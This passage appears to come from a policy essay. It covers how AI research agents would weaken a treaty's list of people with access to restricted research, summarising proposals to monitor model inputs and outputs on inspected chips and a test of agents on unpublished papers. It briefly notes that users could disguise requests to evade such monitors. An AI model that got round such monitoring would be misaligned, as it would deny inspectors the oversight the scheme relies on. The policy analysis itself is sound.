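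The people who remained hard to replace would be those who can tell a promising idea from a dead end. Training logs and job titles don't reliably identify them, so the access rule would become less precise. Agents also change which outsiders matter, because the theorist with a laptop could have an agent write and run experiments she never had the skills or assistants to do herself. The case for listing people like her would grow while lists in general became less informative.

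Scher argues that automating research makes verification harder in some ways and easier in others. AI systems are easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers, especially small models that run on ordinary computers. But closely monitoring a machine raises fewer moral and legal objections than monitoring a person as closely. Inspectors could use a program to read all inputs and outputs of models on monitored chips and flag conversations that look like restricted research. Requiring an agent to register its experiments would not restrict anyone's academic freedom, although the human instructing it might object to the surveillance.

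Scher acknowledges that users could disguise their requests and that the method works only if inspectors monitor nearly all the relevant chips, since running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. He also considers preventing research-capable models from being built, for instance by limiting computer code to 5 percent of training data. That would come too late for capable models whose weights are already public.

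A treaty could extend the access rule to anyone who directs research agents, but the threshold would be hard to set. Kirgis and colleagues gave each agent a $3,000 model budget, which many doctoral students could raise. A threshold low enough to include such projects would put much of the field on the list, while a higher one would leave out the small projects that agents make possible.

Negotiators could instead have the list expire when evidence shows it is no longer useful. The test that Kirgis and colleagues designed works with any unpublished paper whose authors agree to grade the result, so a treaty body could repeat it every year on new papers. If the authors began accepting what the agents wrote, inspectors would know that the list was no longer much help in identifying who could run a secret project, and they could shift their effort to finding chips.
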